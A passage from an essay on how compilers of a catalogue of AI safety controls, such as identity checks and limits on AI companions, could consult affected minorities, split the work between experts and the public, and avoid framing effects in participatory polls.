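Controls affect some members of the public more than others, and a majority can easily approve a check that barely affects most of its members. Adults with passports may vote for document checks that shut out people without one, and people who never use AI companions may favour restrictions on those who do. A representative poll of 1,000 people would include too few of either minority to measure their views reliably, so a catalogue's compilers would need to consult them separately.

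Such consultation can also bring up controls that pollsters don't ask about. Several of the AI companion users interviewed by Eom and colleagues had complained to a company about a harmful experience and got a dismissive answer or none. The researchers concluded that companies should offer better ways to report harm and to appeal against disruptive safety measures. The MIT scan of proposed controls by Saeri and colleagues already includes reporting channels and appeal processes for users.

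The two groups could also divide the work. Experts would estimate how much a control reduces a particular risk, how often it fails and what drawbacks it has. Members of the public would use those estimates to judge which drawbacks are acceptable, and for which risks. They might accept document checks for help with dangerous biology and reject them for ordinary conversation. A catalogue could list a disputed control along with both sets of findings, which would be more useful to a company than a recommendation alone. But where a standard requires companies to justify every control they leave out, even a listing with caveats puts pressure on them to adopt the control.

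Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* shows how part of this might work. The organisers recruited a group that matched the US census and had them vote on statements about AI risks, including who should measure and reduce the risks, how often, and whether the public should see the results. The organisers wrote the first statements so that the earliest participants had something to vote on, and based them on possible ways of testing AI systems. The results of a similar exercise on controls would depend heavily on the first statements. Describing an identity check only as "protecting children", or only as "giving your passport to an AI company", could largely determine the result before anyone voted.
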